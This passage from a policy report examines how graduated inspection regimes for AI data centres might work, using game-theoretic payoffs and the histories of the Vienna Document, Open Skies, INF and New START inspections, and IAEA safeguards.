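| Stage | Yearly benefit | One-time gain from cheating or leaving | Discounted value of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | 1 | 2 | 28.2 |
| Escorted visits | 2 | 5 | 33.3 |
| Inventory inspections | 4 | 12 | 37.6 |
| Workload checks | 7 | 25 | 40 |
| Challenge inspections and continuous monitoring | 10 | 35 | 40 |

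At the last stage, continuing is worth 8 next year, 6.4 the year after, and so on, for a total of 40. In every row, continuing is worth more than the one-time gain from cheating, so both states have reason to stay. This assumes that every violation is detected. If monitoring at the last stage caught only three violations in four, a cheater would expect to gain 35 and lose only 30.

If each year instead counts for only 60 percent as much as the one before, the value of continuing from workload checks falls to 15, well below the gain of 25 from cheating, so neither state should agree to go that far. The earlier stages then lose most of their value because they no longer lead to workload checks. Inventory inspections that continued indefinitely would be worth 6 in future benefits, against a gain of 12 from cheating. Escorted visits would be worth 3 against 5, and declarations 1.5 against 2.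 The whole sequence therefore fails, including the annual list, which seemed to require almost no sacrifice. Harack and colleagues point out that faster detection and response can have the same effect as patience, which is a reason to prefer monthly checks to yearly ones.

With the original discount rate, the last stage would hold even if the states went straight to it. Starting small still helps because neither state can be sure how the other values the payoffs, and a state with a dishonest partner loses much less at the first stage than at the last. But suppose one state secretly expects to gain 60 by cheating at the last stage. It will cheat then, because 60 is more than 40. Until then it will behave perfectly, since cheating earlier would forfeit the larger gain, so its rival would learn nothing about its intentions from four years of good conduct.

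Slower growth in the stakes would help because it would give a dishonest state less reason to wait. On these figures, the gain from cheating would have to grow by less than 25 percent a year, so it would take more than 12 years to rise from 2 to 35, a very long time at the rate of technical progress that Scher and colleagues cite.

The table also treats the gain from leaving as fixed, though inspectors learn more every year. If each year at the last stage adds 2 to that gain, it reaches 41 after three years, and leaving becomes the better choice. A state that foresees this has reason to leave even earlier. But if half of the information goes out of date each year, the gain never passes 39 and the agreement survives. Chip counts probably do go out of date about that fast, but an inspector who has understood a training method keeps that knowledge.

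Coe and Vaynman's model has the same weakness. In it, a host that shuts inspectors out regains the military position it had before it let them in, even though the inspectors would remember what they learned. In *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (2002), the economists Ben Lockwood and Jonathan Thomas studied cooperation that partners can increase but never take back. In their main case, cooperation grows step by step but stops short of the level that would be best for both sides, however patient they are. Host states can take back access but not information, so inspections fall somewhere between the two models. A real sequence of inspections could plausibly stall partway.

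A state that expects to win the AI race has another reason to refuse access. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance, so that neither is taken by surprise. If a lead in AI is lasting and decisive, early warning mainly helps the state that is behind, and the leader would give up part of its advantage for little in return. Daley thinks such an agreement is most plausible when neither side is certain that a lead would last. Uncertainty about who is ahead might therefore help negotiators, but inspections would reduce that uncertainty.

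### Better analysis also means better spying

Daley argues that satellites, sensors and automated analysis can worsen the trade-off, even though they let a state check more while entering less. The software that detects a forbidden training run can also reveal other information in the same data. A series of short compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a record of chip failures might reveal how reliable a country's computing is. The inspecting state can also store the data and analyze it years later with much better AI, so the host has to guess what future systems will be able to infer.

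This can set off a feedback loop. A host that fears these inferences releases less data, so its rival is less sure that the host is complying. Politicians in the rival state cite this uncertainty to demand closer inspection, which makes the host more afraid of spying.

The loop is plausible, but Daley doesn't show how strong it is, and better analysis sometimes has the opposite effect. The effect depends on whether a new tool works from outside or needs data the host must hand over. Coe and Vaynman attribute several Cold War agreements to satellites, which let each side count missiles without sending anyone in. Better analysis of satellite images reduces the need for access, but job records become more dangerous to share as analysis of them improves.

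Daley's remedy is a monitoring system that can separate the compliance signal from all other information, a property he calls "filterability". The system should provide the agreed information and let the host check what it collected, kept and passed on. Before anyone relies on it, a joint technical body would test how much it leaks when someone asks many questions in a row or combines the answers with outside data. Early experiments have reduced such leakage on a few small tasks, but Daley calls it conjecture that the same approach would work for a large data center and a hostile state. He expects filterability to slow the loop but not stop it.

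Another option, suggested by Coe and Vaynman, is a trusted third party that sees everything but reports only whether the host is complying. In principle, this removes the trade-off. But the UN inspectors in Iraq were also supposed to be independent, and if a rival's intelligence service can infiltrate the monitoring body, the host is no safer.

### Three inspections or seven

Even a perfectly filtered signal leaves some doubt, and governments have to decide how much they can accept. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. Daley recounts that Khrushchev offered three inspections a year while Washington asked for seven. They also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the talks failed. The treaty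 they signed later that year, the most famous success of small steps, left out underground tests, which would have required inspectors.

The two governments' dispute over seven inspections or three was about how much risk to tolerate and how much spying to allow. No seismologist had calculated that seven were enough and three were too few. If there had been 100 ambiguous tremors a year, inspectors who picked sites at random would have had a 7 percent chance of visiting a given secret test with seven inspections, and a 3 percent chance with three. Neither would have offered much assurance unless inspectors had other intelligence about where to go.

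Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, *The Politics of Verification* (1999). Gallagher found that technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable positions but still leaves more than one. For example, people disagreed about whether a state could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method could work, but how well depended on the rock, the construction and what other traces the work would leave. Opponents of a test ban assumed conditions that favored the cheater, while supporters stressed the difficulty of the method and the consequences of getting caught.

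Negotiators on AI would face the same kind of argument. They would have to agree on how large a hidden training run the system must detect, how quickly and with what probability, and how to count a run split among many sites. Some objections would expose real flaws, but others would come from people who oppose any agreement and can always describe one more way to cheat. Daley proposes that both sides agree beforehand on which methods of cheating to test, run the tests jointly, and publish the ranges of uncertainty. This would make it harder to raise the standard each time a system came close to meeting it, though the states would still have to choose the standard.

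Theory can help them notice a bad plan, such as a sequence whose last stage gives both sides a reason to leave. It can also show which facts are worth collecting, including how much inspectors learn and how quickly that knowledge loses value. It cannot supply those facts, and small changes in the invented figures above reversed the result. It also cannot show that rivals want an agreement. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, from Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, puts that willingness ahead of enforcement. Vaynman and Volpe set politics aside to isolate the effect of technology. Vaynman later considers politics in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), which, according to its New Books Network page, argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or by social unrest can make arms control possible.

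## The record of the Vienna Document and the Open Skies Treaty

Europe's CSBMs are the longest-running attempt by rival states to start with small measures and build on them. In 1975 the states agreed to notify each other of very large army exercises. By 1992 they were admitting inspectors at short notice and exchanging lists of their army units, and had signed a treaty allowing each other to photograph their whole territory from the air. By 2023 much of this access had ended.

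### From letters to inspections

Thirty-five countries signed the Helsinki Final Act in August 1975: the United States, Canada and every European state except Albania. Its *Document on confidence-building measures and certain aspects of security and disarmament* called for 21 days' notice of maneuvers with more than 25,000 troops. Countries could invite observers, but none could demand an inspection. The Soviet Union had to report only exercises within 250 kilometers of its European borders, which left out most of the country. Lachowski (2004), in *Confidence- and Security-Building Measures in the New Europe*, writes that negotiators first included the measures to justify the word "security" in the conference's title.

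In the first ten years, notices from the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact were often incomplete or unclear, and its members seldom invited NATO observers. The worst abuses came in 1980 and 1981, when Moscow wanted Poland's government to suppress the Solidarity trade union. Advance notice did little to reassure Poland, because the exercises were meant to intimidate it. In 1980, East Germany announced an exercise with about 40,000 troops. In spring 1981, four Warsaw Pact armies exercised in Poland without notice, supposedly because they involved no more than 25,000 troops in total. That autumn, the Soviet Union announced maneuvers without giving their name or size, and described an area roughly as large as Poland. About 100,000 troops apparently took part.

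Negotiators met again in Stockholm in January 1984 and spent most of the first eighteen months arguing about what kind of agreement to write. The Soviet bloc preferred general declarations, while NATO wanted specific duties. According to the history in the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament* (1986), a substantial agreement became likely only in late summer 1986, when the Soviet Union showed it would accept inspections on its territory. The conference had to end by September 19, so the delegates stopped the clock that evening and finished on the 22nd.

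Under the Stockholm rules, a government that doubted another's compliance could name an area to inspect, up to the size an army-level exercise would need. It had to give reasons, but the host couldn't delay the inspection by disputing them. The host had to reply within 24 hours of the request and let the team into the country within 36. Up to four inspectors could then spend 48 hours inspecting the area from the ground, the air or both, using their own maps, cameras and binoculars. Their report went to every participating country. No country had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country. An American team made the first inspection on Soviet soil in August 1987, at an exercise near Minsk.

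Inspectors could count the tanks in a field and watch where they went, but the host could still keep them out of military installations and other sensitive points, as well as the insides of ships, vehicles and aircraft.

The main rules on exercises developed as follows:

| Document | Notice required | Observers | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki, 1975 | 21 days, for more than 25,000 troops | Optional | None |
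| Stockholm, 1986 | 42 days, for 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | Required at 17,000 troops | Up to three inspections a year |
| Vienna, 1990 | Same as Stockholm | Same as Stockholm | Evaluation visits added |
| Vienna, 1992 | 42 days, for 9,000 troops or 250 tanks | Required at 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | Inspections and evaluation visits |
| Vienna, 1994, 1999 and 2011 | As in 1992, or for 500 armored vehicles or 250 artillery pieces | As in 1992, or at 500 armored vehicles or 250 artillery pieces | Inspections and evaluation visits |

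The first Vienna Document, in 1990, covered more than military exercises. Members began to exchange yearly data on their units, major weapons and military budgets, and they could make evaluation visits to check a unit against its reported data. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023), a country must accept between one and 15 of these visits a year, depending on how many units it has. Of all the European measures, these visits were the closest to an inventory inspection of a data center. A state worried about unusual military activity could also ask for an explanation, and then for a meeting.

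The Vienna Document's rules hardly expanded after 1994. The OSCE described the 2011 edition as the end of an 11-year deadlock, but the thresholds did not change. The Arms Control Association points out that Russia and NATO members have both wanted to modernize the document, but never at the same time. Before 2014, Russia made proposals, but the United States and its allies showed no interest, mainly because Russia had suspended its participation in a treaty limiting conventional forces. Later in the decade, NATO members became willing to modernize the document, but Russia withdrew its proposals.

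### What the rules let armies hide

Some of the loopholes were deliberate. If a commander started an exercise without warning the troops taking part, the host country did not have to notify other countries until it began. It didn't have to invite observers unless the exercise lasted more than 72 hours. Armies want this exception so they can test how fast they react. In late February 2014, Russia called a surprise drill of about 150,000 troops while its forces were taking control of Crimea.

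The thresholds also applied to a single exercise under a single command, so a state could divide one large exercise into several small ones on paper. In June 1999 Russia rehearsed a war with NATO in Zapad-99, an exercise that reportedly involved up to 50,000 troops from five military districts. When Germany asked, Russia replied that the exercise hadn't reached the level that required notice. For Zapad-2017 Russia declared 12,700 troops, just below the 13,000 at which it would have had to invite observers from every member.

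A limit on AI training runs would have the same weakness, because it would depend on what counts as a single run. A developer could train a model to just below the limit, save it, and resume training months later under another project's name. The definition would have to cover all of a model's training, which would require records of where each set of weights came from.

The rules mostly excluded navies and air forces unless they were supporting troops on land. The Soviet Union, and later Russia, repeatedly proposed measures for navies, and the United States led the opposition. A country that leads in some kind of military computing will probably want to exclude it from inspections for similar reasons.

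Countries also neglected some of the duties they had accepted. Lachowski reports that by 2002, 15 of the 47 members with armed forces had not invited anyone to a military facility, a unit or an exercise. These 15 countries faced no penalty.

The number of exercises large enough to require notice fell from 48 in 1987 to 10 in 1990 and one in 2003, by Lachowski's count. Much of the decline was welcome, because the Warsaw Pact had dissolved, budgets had shrunk and some training had moved to computers. But armies could also do more with fewer troops, so important exercises increasingly fell below the thresholds. In 1997 France, Germany and Poland proposed lowering the threshold for notice to 5,000 troops, but the members couldn't agree.

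The threshold for notice fell from 25,000 troops to 9,000 in 17 years, a factor of almost three. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of AI capability falls by about the same factor every year. Negotiating every change to a threshold for training runs would be far too slow, so the agreement would need a built-in schedule for lowering it or a technical body with the power to do so.

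### Cameras with a limit

The idea of Open Skies is older than the Helsinki measures. In July 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their territory freely from the air. Observers on the ground would help confirm the military information they exchanged. The Soviet Union denounced the proposal as an attempt to legitimize spying. Within a year the United States was flying U-2 spy planes over the Soviet Union without permission, and both countries later had reconnaissance satellites. Members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact signed the *Treaty on Open Skies* in March 1992. It took effect in January 2002, after Russia and Belarus ratified it.

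One country could fly over another only as often as the other could fly over it. The United States had to accept up to 42 flights a year, as did Russia and Belarus together, while Portugal had to accept two. The visiting country gave at least 72 hours' notice of its arrival and presented its route after landing. It could fly over any part of the host's territory.

The Open Skies Treaty's limits on equipment are especially useful as a model for data centers. Aircraft could carry only cameras, video cameras, infrared scanners and radar, and every member had to be able to buy the same types commercially. Ground resolution could be no finer than 30 centimeters for cameras, 50 centimeters for infrared scanners and three meters for radar. At a resolution of 30 centimeters, two objects closer together than that blur into one. Aircraft could not collect radio or other electronic signals. The sensors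 stayed covered on the way to and from the observation area, and crew members couldn't remove the covers from inside the aircraft.

Members of the Open Skies Treaty could inspect each other's aircraft and sensors. The host sent its own monitors aboard a visiting aircraft, or it could insist on supplying the aircraft itself, but then had to provide the full set of sensors at the permitted quality. Every member could buy copies of the images from any flight. By 2020, members had flown more than 1,500 missions.

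Open Skies flights gave the United States relatively little information that it couldn't get from its own satellites. Smaller countries gained more, because they had few satellites or none, and because they could show the shared images in public without exposing a secret source. A photograph at 30-centimeter resolution can show whether a vehicle is a tank or a truck, but the notice period gave the host time to move the vehicle or drive it into a shed. Over a data center, the same photograph would show cooling units, transformers and new construction, but nothing about the chips indoors.

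Disputes about flight routes began well before the treaty broke down. Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometers. It cited the disruption that a long Polish flight had caused to civil aviation in 2014. Russia also kept flights away from its border with two breakaway regions of Georgia, and in 2019 it refused a flight over a large military exercise. The United States responded to some of these restrictions with its own, including limits on Russian flights over Hawaii.

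Data center operators could cite many similar reasons to turn inspectors away, such as an electrical fault, a cooling failure or a contract with a customer, and some would be true. An agreement could let the host postpone a visit for such a reason but require it to seal the racks or leave the instruments running in the meantime.

### How access ended

In March 2014 Ukraine invited unarmed military observers under the Vienna Document's provision for voluntary visits. According to the OSCE, their task was to dispel concerns. Armed men turned them back at the entrance to Crimea. The encyclopedia article *Vienna Document* reports that by October, 27 countries had taken part in 19 checks in Ukraine, and 11 countries in five checks in Russia. No checks could take place in the parts of Ukraine that its government no longer controlled.

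The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020, although several European allies had asked it to stay. It cited Russia's restrictions and accused Russia of using the images to choose missile targets, a simple example of the trade-off between transparency and security. Russia then demanded guarantees that the remaining members would not pass images to Washington. It was not satisfied with their answers and left in December 2021. Sharing images with every member had made the system fairer, but it also gave Russia a reason to leave once the United States had gone.

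The Vienna Document was also in trouble by then. Many countries had stopped hosting inspections in 2020, citing the pandemic. Under the Stockholm rules, an inspection prevented by an emergency didn't count against the host's quota, but an emergency could last for years. In February 2021 senior Russian delegates missed an OSCE seminar on military doctrine for the first time, according to the Security and Human Rights Monitor's *2011 Vienna Document* page.

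In spring 2021 Russia massed troops near Ukraine. Ukraine formally asked for an explanation under the Vienna Document in April, and Russia stayed away from the meeting that followed. Several countries tried the same procedure in December. In February 2022 the Baltic states asked about a joint Russian-Belarusian exercise in Belarus, where NATO expected about 30,000 Russian troops. They were told that the exercise was below the limit. Russian forces invaded Ukraine on February 24, partly from Belarus.

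The consultations revealed almost nothing about Russia's intentions. Western governments relied on satellites and intelligence, and the United States publicly warned of an invasion. Russia's absence from the meeting was itself a bad sign, but Russia faced few consequences for it. An agreement on data centers would need a stronger response to a missed meeting. For example, the draft by Scher and colleagues requires an operator to switch off chips if inspectors can't determine what they are used for.

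Members of the Vienna Document kept exchanging military data electronically for a while after the invasion, but Russia stopped taking part in 2023. The document still exists, and most other members still follow parts of it.

### Did the measures build trust?

Supporters think the measures changed how governments treat each other. *Recent Developments in the Field of Arms Control* (von Arx, 2012) credits Europe's arms control agreements with a "culture of openness and transparency". Alyson Bailes, then director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, wrote in the preface to Lachowski's book that CSBMs eased tension between the blocs. She also thought they helped the Soviet Union end without a military crisis. The PIR Center (2022), a Russian research organization, argues more modestly that the Vienna Document gives officers and officials a practical way to work with each other,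 and that Europe has few others.

The order of events mostly supports a more skeptical view. The measures were in force for ten years after Helsinki while relations got worse, as the Soviet Union deployed new missiles in Europe and invaded Afghanistan, and Poland's government imposed martial law. The breakthrough on inspections came after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in the Soviet Union, and he had his own reasons for wanting more openness. The rules expanded quickly as the Cold War ended and stalled when relations cooled. Lachowski writes that CSBMs may have been a catalyst for the 1990 treaty that limited tanks and artillery in Europe, but he gives the main credit to political change in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe.

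The fall in large exercises doesn't settle the question either. States hold fewer exercises when they trust each other or when they have run out of money, and both explanations applied in 1990 and 1991.

However, good relations alone do not easily explain some of the record. In 1981, a very tense year, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed to extend the measures to the Ural Mountains. The Stockholm inspections began before the much more intrusive ones under the 1987 missile treaty, so officers on both sides already had some practice. Open Skies flights over Russia continued for years after it took Crimea. The measures seem to have preserved some access after the goodwill behind them had gone, even if they created little goodwill themselves. This judgment is based on one continent and one long rivalry, and we cannot know how the 1980s would have gone without the Stockholm Document.

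If this is right, two hostile governments could exchange lists of data centers for a decade and get no further, as happened after Helsinki. The early stages might still be useful for what they reveal, but success at one stage would be a poor predictor of success at the next. Preparation would matter more. NATO presented its proposals for notice, observers and inspections seven days after the Stockholm conference opened. When Soviet policy changed two and a half years later, much of the detailed work was already done, and the delegates could finish within weeks. Engineers could similarly design and test instruments for data centers long before either government is willing to install them.

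### Applying the rules to data centers

Quotas should carry over fairly well. They protect a host from constant inspections and limit how much its rival can learn in a year. But equal quotas would expose a larger share of the sites in the state that has fewer. If one state has 200 large data centers, its rival has 50, and each may inspect ten a year, inspectors would see 5 percent of the first state's sites and 20 percent of its rival's. The Vienna Document's evaluation visits avoid this problem with proportional quotas, under which a country with more units has to accept more visits, up to a limit of 15. The state with more data centers would find proportional quotas less attractive because it would have to accept more inspections.

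A quota can also run out before a state with doubts gets to inspect. The Stockholm rules required a host to accept only three inspections a year from all other members combined, so three friendly governments could in principle have used them up by spring. Two rivals inspecting each other would not have this problem, but a larger agreement should reserve some inspections for states that have doubts.

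The limits on sensors may be the most useful thing to copy. Negotiators could agree on what an instrument measures, how precisely and how often, and let both sides examine it before use. A meter that recorded a building's power once a minute might show when most of the chips were busy, but reveal less about their work than a meter that took thousands of readings a second. Both governments could receive the same data, so the host would know what its rival had learned. Sharing the data with 30 other countries, as under Open Skies, would be much harder to accept, because a company's computing patterns might interest its competitors as well as foreign armies.

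The time limits for inspections don't transfer well to data centers. Under the Stockholm rules, inspectors could enter a country 36 hours after requesting a visit, and an army of 13,000 couldn't pack up and leave in that time. But a 35-hour training run at a site like Omaha could be over before the inspectors arrived. Short-notice visits would be more useful for finding undeclared chips, which take a long time to move.

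Military exercises also take place outdoors, where satellites can often see them, so Stockholm inspectors could begin with a good idea of what they were looking for. A data center runs day and night behind walls. The host's right to exclude "sensitive points" did little to weaken inspections when inspectors had an area of countryside to survey, but an agreement on data centers would have to list what the host may hide rather than let the host decide.

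The Cold War balance was also unusually stable. Lachowski lists this stability among the conditions that let the blocs start talking, along with a shared wish to avoid nuclear war, a permanent forum for negotiation and a group of neutral countries that helped behind the scenes. Tanks stayed in service for decades, so a year's delay in sharing military data mattered little. The United States and China may share an interest in avoiding an AI disaster, but the balance between them can change with each generation of models.

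### Miotto's proposal for military AI

The Vienna Document could also cover some uses of AI directly. *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025) proposes adapting several of the document's measures to AI in the tanks, armored vehicles and aircraft it already covers. Because of the war in Ukraine, Miotto doesn't expect members to amend the document soon. Miotto, who works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre, instead recommends voluntary measures, which countries outside Europe could copy.

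States would begin by adding AI to the defense plans they exchange, including estimated research spending, lists of weapons that use AI and any changes in military doctrine. Senior officers would discuss these at the OSCE's existing seminars. If an AI-guided drone's navigation failed and it strayed into a neighbor's airspace, the state that owned it would explain the incident through the Vienna Document's procedure for hazardous incidents. States could also build a shared record of such incidents on the secure network they already use to exchange military data.

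Miotto also proposes that states demonstrate new weapons that use AI, as the Vienna Document already requires for new types of major equipment. An army could show observers how an armored vehicle plans its route without giving them the software. He thinks governments might enjoy showing off their weapons. He considers inspection of AI software unlikely because states want to hide their weaknesses as well as their strengths, and experts don't yet agree on how to test whether such systems behave as intended. He also leaves out observing military exercises, which he considers too intrusive.

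Miotto concentrates on hardware because a neighbor who sees a new drone at the border may care more about why it is there than about how well its software works. This is reasonable for drones but less helpful for data centers, where the software is what matters. His approach would support declarations and perhaps escorted visits at data centers, but it would not provide a workload check.

The proposal is also somewhat circular, because Miotto writes that negotiating CSBMs depends on trust between the parties, and building trust is a large part of what the measures are for. His best answer is the OSCE's experience with computer security. Between 2013 and 2016 its members, including Russia and the United States, adopted sixteen voluntary measures, such as sharing national strategies and reporting vulnerabilities. They adopted some of these after Russia had taken Crimea, so governments on bad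 terms can agree on measures that require little of them. A comparable first step for data centers might be a yearly forecast of planned construction and power use, modeled on the Vienna Document's exchange of defense plans. Much of that information becomes public anyway when companies apply for building permits and grid connections, at least in countries that publish the applications.

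## The record of weapons inspections, from joint experiments to permanent monitors

The Vienna Document and the Open Skies Treaty did not require countries to shrink their armies. Treaties that did limit weapons gave foreign inspectors much closer access. For almost 13 years, Soviet and then Russian officers lived in Utah and checked trucks leaving a rocket-motor plant. But inspectors who regularly visited Iraq's nuclear sites missed a weapons program in the buildings next door.

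### One explosion, two readings

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither country ratified it for 16 years, though both said they were complying. American scientists estimated the size of Soviet tests from the waves that reached seismographs in other countries. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) traces their overestimates to a formula based largely on tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. Rock under the Soviet test sites carries them better, so an explosion of the same size looks bigger. When the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska in 1965, the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons. Government reviewers agreed in 1977 to correct for the difference, but out of caution they recommended only about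 half the correction the data suggested. From 1981 to 1990 the United States repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

The Reagan administration wanted to measure at the test site instead. Its method, called CORRTEX, used an electrical cable in a hole about ten meters from the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortened indicated the yield. The two governments agreed on a Joint Verification Experiment, in which each would set off one nuclear explosion at its own test site while the other's scientists measured it with their own equipment. The United States hoped to give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept CORRTEX as a routine method, according to a White House statement kept by the Reagan Library (1988). Photographs in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site* show an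 American crew tying down 130,000 pounds of CORRTEX equipment for the flight to the Soviet site.

At the first explosion, in Nevada on August 17, 1988, CORRTEX measured the American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the legal limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismographs gave 140 kilotons, the planned yield, though American officials had dismissed that method as unreliable. The CORRTEX reading was within the 30 percent error its sponsors claimed for it, and one explosion couldn't settle which method was better. The second test followed in September near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. The two presidents signed new verification rules in June 1990 and the treaty was ratified that December, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation attributes to the success of the experiments.

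Some participants thought the personal contact mattered more than the measurements. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* quotes Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation, saying so. Van der Vink and Paine, who favored a complete test ban, were less impressed. CORRTEX can't detect a secret test, because it needs a hole drilled beside a bomb whose location the host has announced. A former Pentagon official said some of his colleagues liked this limitation because long discussions of CORRTEX would delay a complete ban.

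Both sides in this argument had to deal with measurement error. The older seismic method was accurate to within a factor of two, and defense officials told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of looking that small, and a cheater couldn't know in advance which way the error would go. Combining methods also helps. If each of Z independent methods is accurate to within a factor of K, together they are accurate to within

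F = e^(ln K / √Z)

Combining three methods, each uncertain by a factor of two, reduces the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.5. Inspectors might also get a more accurate estimate by combining a data center's power readings with its network traffic, but only if the errors in the two measurements were independent. An operator who ran dummy computations might distort both measurements at once.

Two governments could try a similar experiment with data centers before agreeing to any limits. Each would set aside one hall and run a series of training and inference jobs of known size while both sides measured them. This would show whether an instrument calibrated on one country's chips gives wrong readings on the other's, as the Nevada formula gave wrong estimates for Soviet tests. Each host would also see how much the instruments revealed. However, the host would be trying to be measured correctly,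 so a good result would be little evidence that the instruments would work on an operator who was trying to disguise a job.

### Thirty inspectors at the gate

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. In the first 60 days of inspections, American teams made 114 visits to missile sites and Soviet teams made 31, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

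A factory at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometers from Moscow, posed a harder problem. It had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike, and both left the plant in similar canisters and railcars. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, part of an official US history, describes the negotiators' solution. Up to 30 Americans could live at Votkinsk for up to 13 years, watch the plant's exits around the clock and patrol its fence, but they could not enter the plant. They could tell the missiles apart by using an X-ray machine called CargoScan to measure the second stage inside its railcar, since that stage was 2.87 meters long in an SS-20 and 3.07 meters long in an SS-25. Eight times a year they could also choose a missile and look into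 the open canister.

Soviet inspectors got matching rights at Hercules Plant No. 1 in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile. The plant belonged to a private company and was busy with other work, and 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left each week. The Soviets watched every vehicle that left and measured large cargoes with a tape measure and a fixed rod. Before the inspectors arrived, Hercules and the US On-Site Inspection Agency built a two-mile fence and trained all employees on the treaty and security. The history describes a difficult start, but the agency's director later praised the company's cooperation.

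Magna is a useful precedent for data centers because it shows that a government can bring a private owner into an inspection agreement. But the owner, Hercules, was a defense contractor, so it had good reason to cooperate with the US government. A cloud company would also have to answer to thousands of customers whose work runs on its chips.

CargoScan, the X-ray machine, took much longer than the fence and was still not working when the Americans at Votkinsk celebrated their first year. In March 1990 a missile left the plant during a dispute over whether the machine was ready, which Lifflander (2015) calls a rare low point in carrying out the treaty. The two sides agreed on new procedures and had it running by the end of the month, some 20 months after the inspectors arrived. Officials had already told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that the United States sometimes engaged in technological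 "overkill". UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019) concludes from this treaty and others that settling such disputes often depends more on politics than on technique; joint technical bodies work best when both governments want to avoid a quarrel.

Monitors at the gate of a data center could check that no racks had arrived or left since the last count, which would keep the results of an inventory inspection valid for longer. They would learn almost nothing about the computing done inside. They could also miss a finished AI model leaving, because it can be sent over a cable or carried out in somebody's pocket, whereas a missile has to leave its factory on a railcar.

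### From permanent monitors to no inspections

Over 13 years the United States conducted 851 INF inspections, while the Soviet Union and its successor states conducted 540, according to International Information Programs, a US State Department outlet. The right to inspect ended on May 31, 2001. The American team stayed at Votkinsk under START, the 1991 treaty that reduced long-range nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association notes that Russia had the same right in the United States but did not use it.

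The next major treaty, New START, took effect in 2011 and dropped the permanent monitors. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that the monitoring had been expensive and not very useful, citing the chief American negotiator. The two countries with the most experience of resident inspectors decided they could do without them, which is a reason to doubt that such inspectors are the natural last stage for data centers.

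New START's inspectors relied on short visits instead. They compared the missiles at a base with the host's list. To let them count the warheads on a missile, the host opened its front end and put a soft cover over the contents, so that inspectors could see the number of shapes but not the design. This was managed access at its most successful, because the number of warheads was easy to reveal without revealing their design. A data center could similarly cover screens and cable labels while inspectors count chips, but no cover will hide a computing job's contents and still let inspectors learn its purpose.

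The inspections stopped during the pandemic, and *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts what followed. Russia formally halted them in August 2022 and suspended its part in the treaty in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. The United States revoked the Russian inspectors' visas that June. Both governments said they would keep to the limits on warheads and missiles, but neither could send anyone to check. The treaty's term ran only to 2026.

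START also allowed each side to suspend nearly all the checks while it dispersed its nuclear forces in a crisis. Neither government wanted inspectors to reveal the location of weapons that might have to survive an attack. Military users of AI data centers would probably ask for the same exception. It would be more dangerous there because a long-range missile force takes years to build, while a forbidden training run could fit into a two-day suspension.

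### What inspectors missed in Iraq

The IAEA checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't use their civilian nuclear material to make them. Each country lists its nuclear sites and keeps accounts of the uranium and plutonium there. Inspectors count and weigh containers, test samples, and leave seals and cameras behind. If the seals are intact and the cameras show no one touching the material, the last count still holds.

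The IAEA bases the frequency of its inspections on how long a country would need to turn nuclear material into a weapon. According to Baker, this usually means inspecting every one, three or twelve months. Under the same rule, inspectors would have to check an AI data center like Omaha more than four times a week to catch a 35-hour training run. In practice, this would require instruments that run continuously.

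Iraq ran a secret weapons program while under these safeguards, partly in buildings next to the sites it had declared. Inspectors could check the declared material but had little power to look elsewhere. The world learned how close Iraq had come to a bomb only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Safeguards also failed to detect secret facilities in Libya, Syria and Iran. An opposition group exposed Iran's program in 2002.

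Baker finds no case of a country trying to divert enough material for a bomb from a site under these safeguards. Governments that wanted to cheat did so elsewhere. This is good evidence that regular inspection deters cheating at the inspected sites, but also a reason not to rely on it alone. Thorough checks of declared data centers might similarly push a forbidden training run into an undeclared warehouse.

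According to the histories Baker cites, the original negotiators left this gap for several reasons. Some expected intelligence agencies to find any secret plant and report it. Others thought most countries couldn't build one, or that governments would never let inspectors move around freely. The assumption about intelligence agencies proved wrong in Iraq, and the other two assumptions became less true over time.

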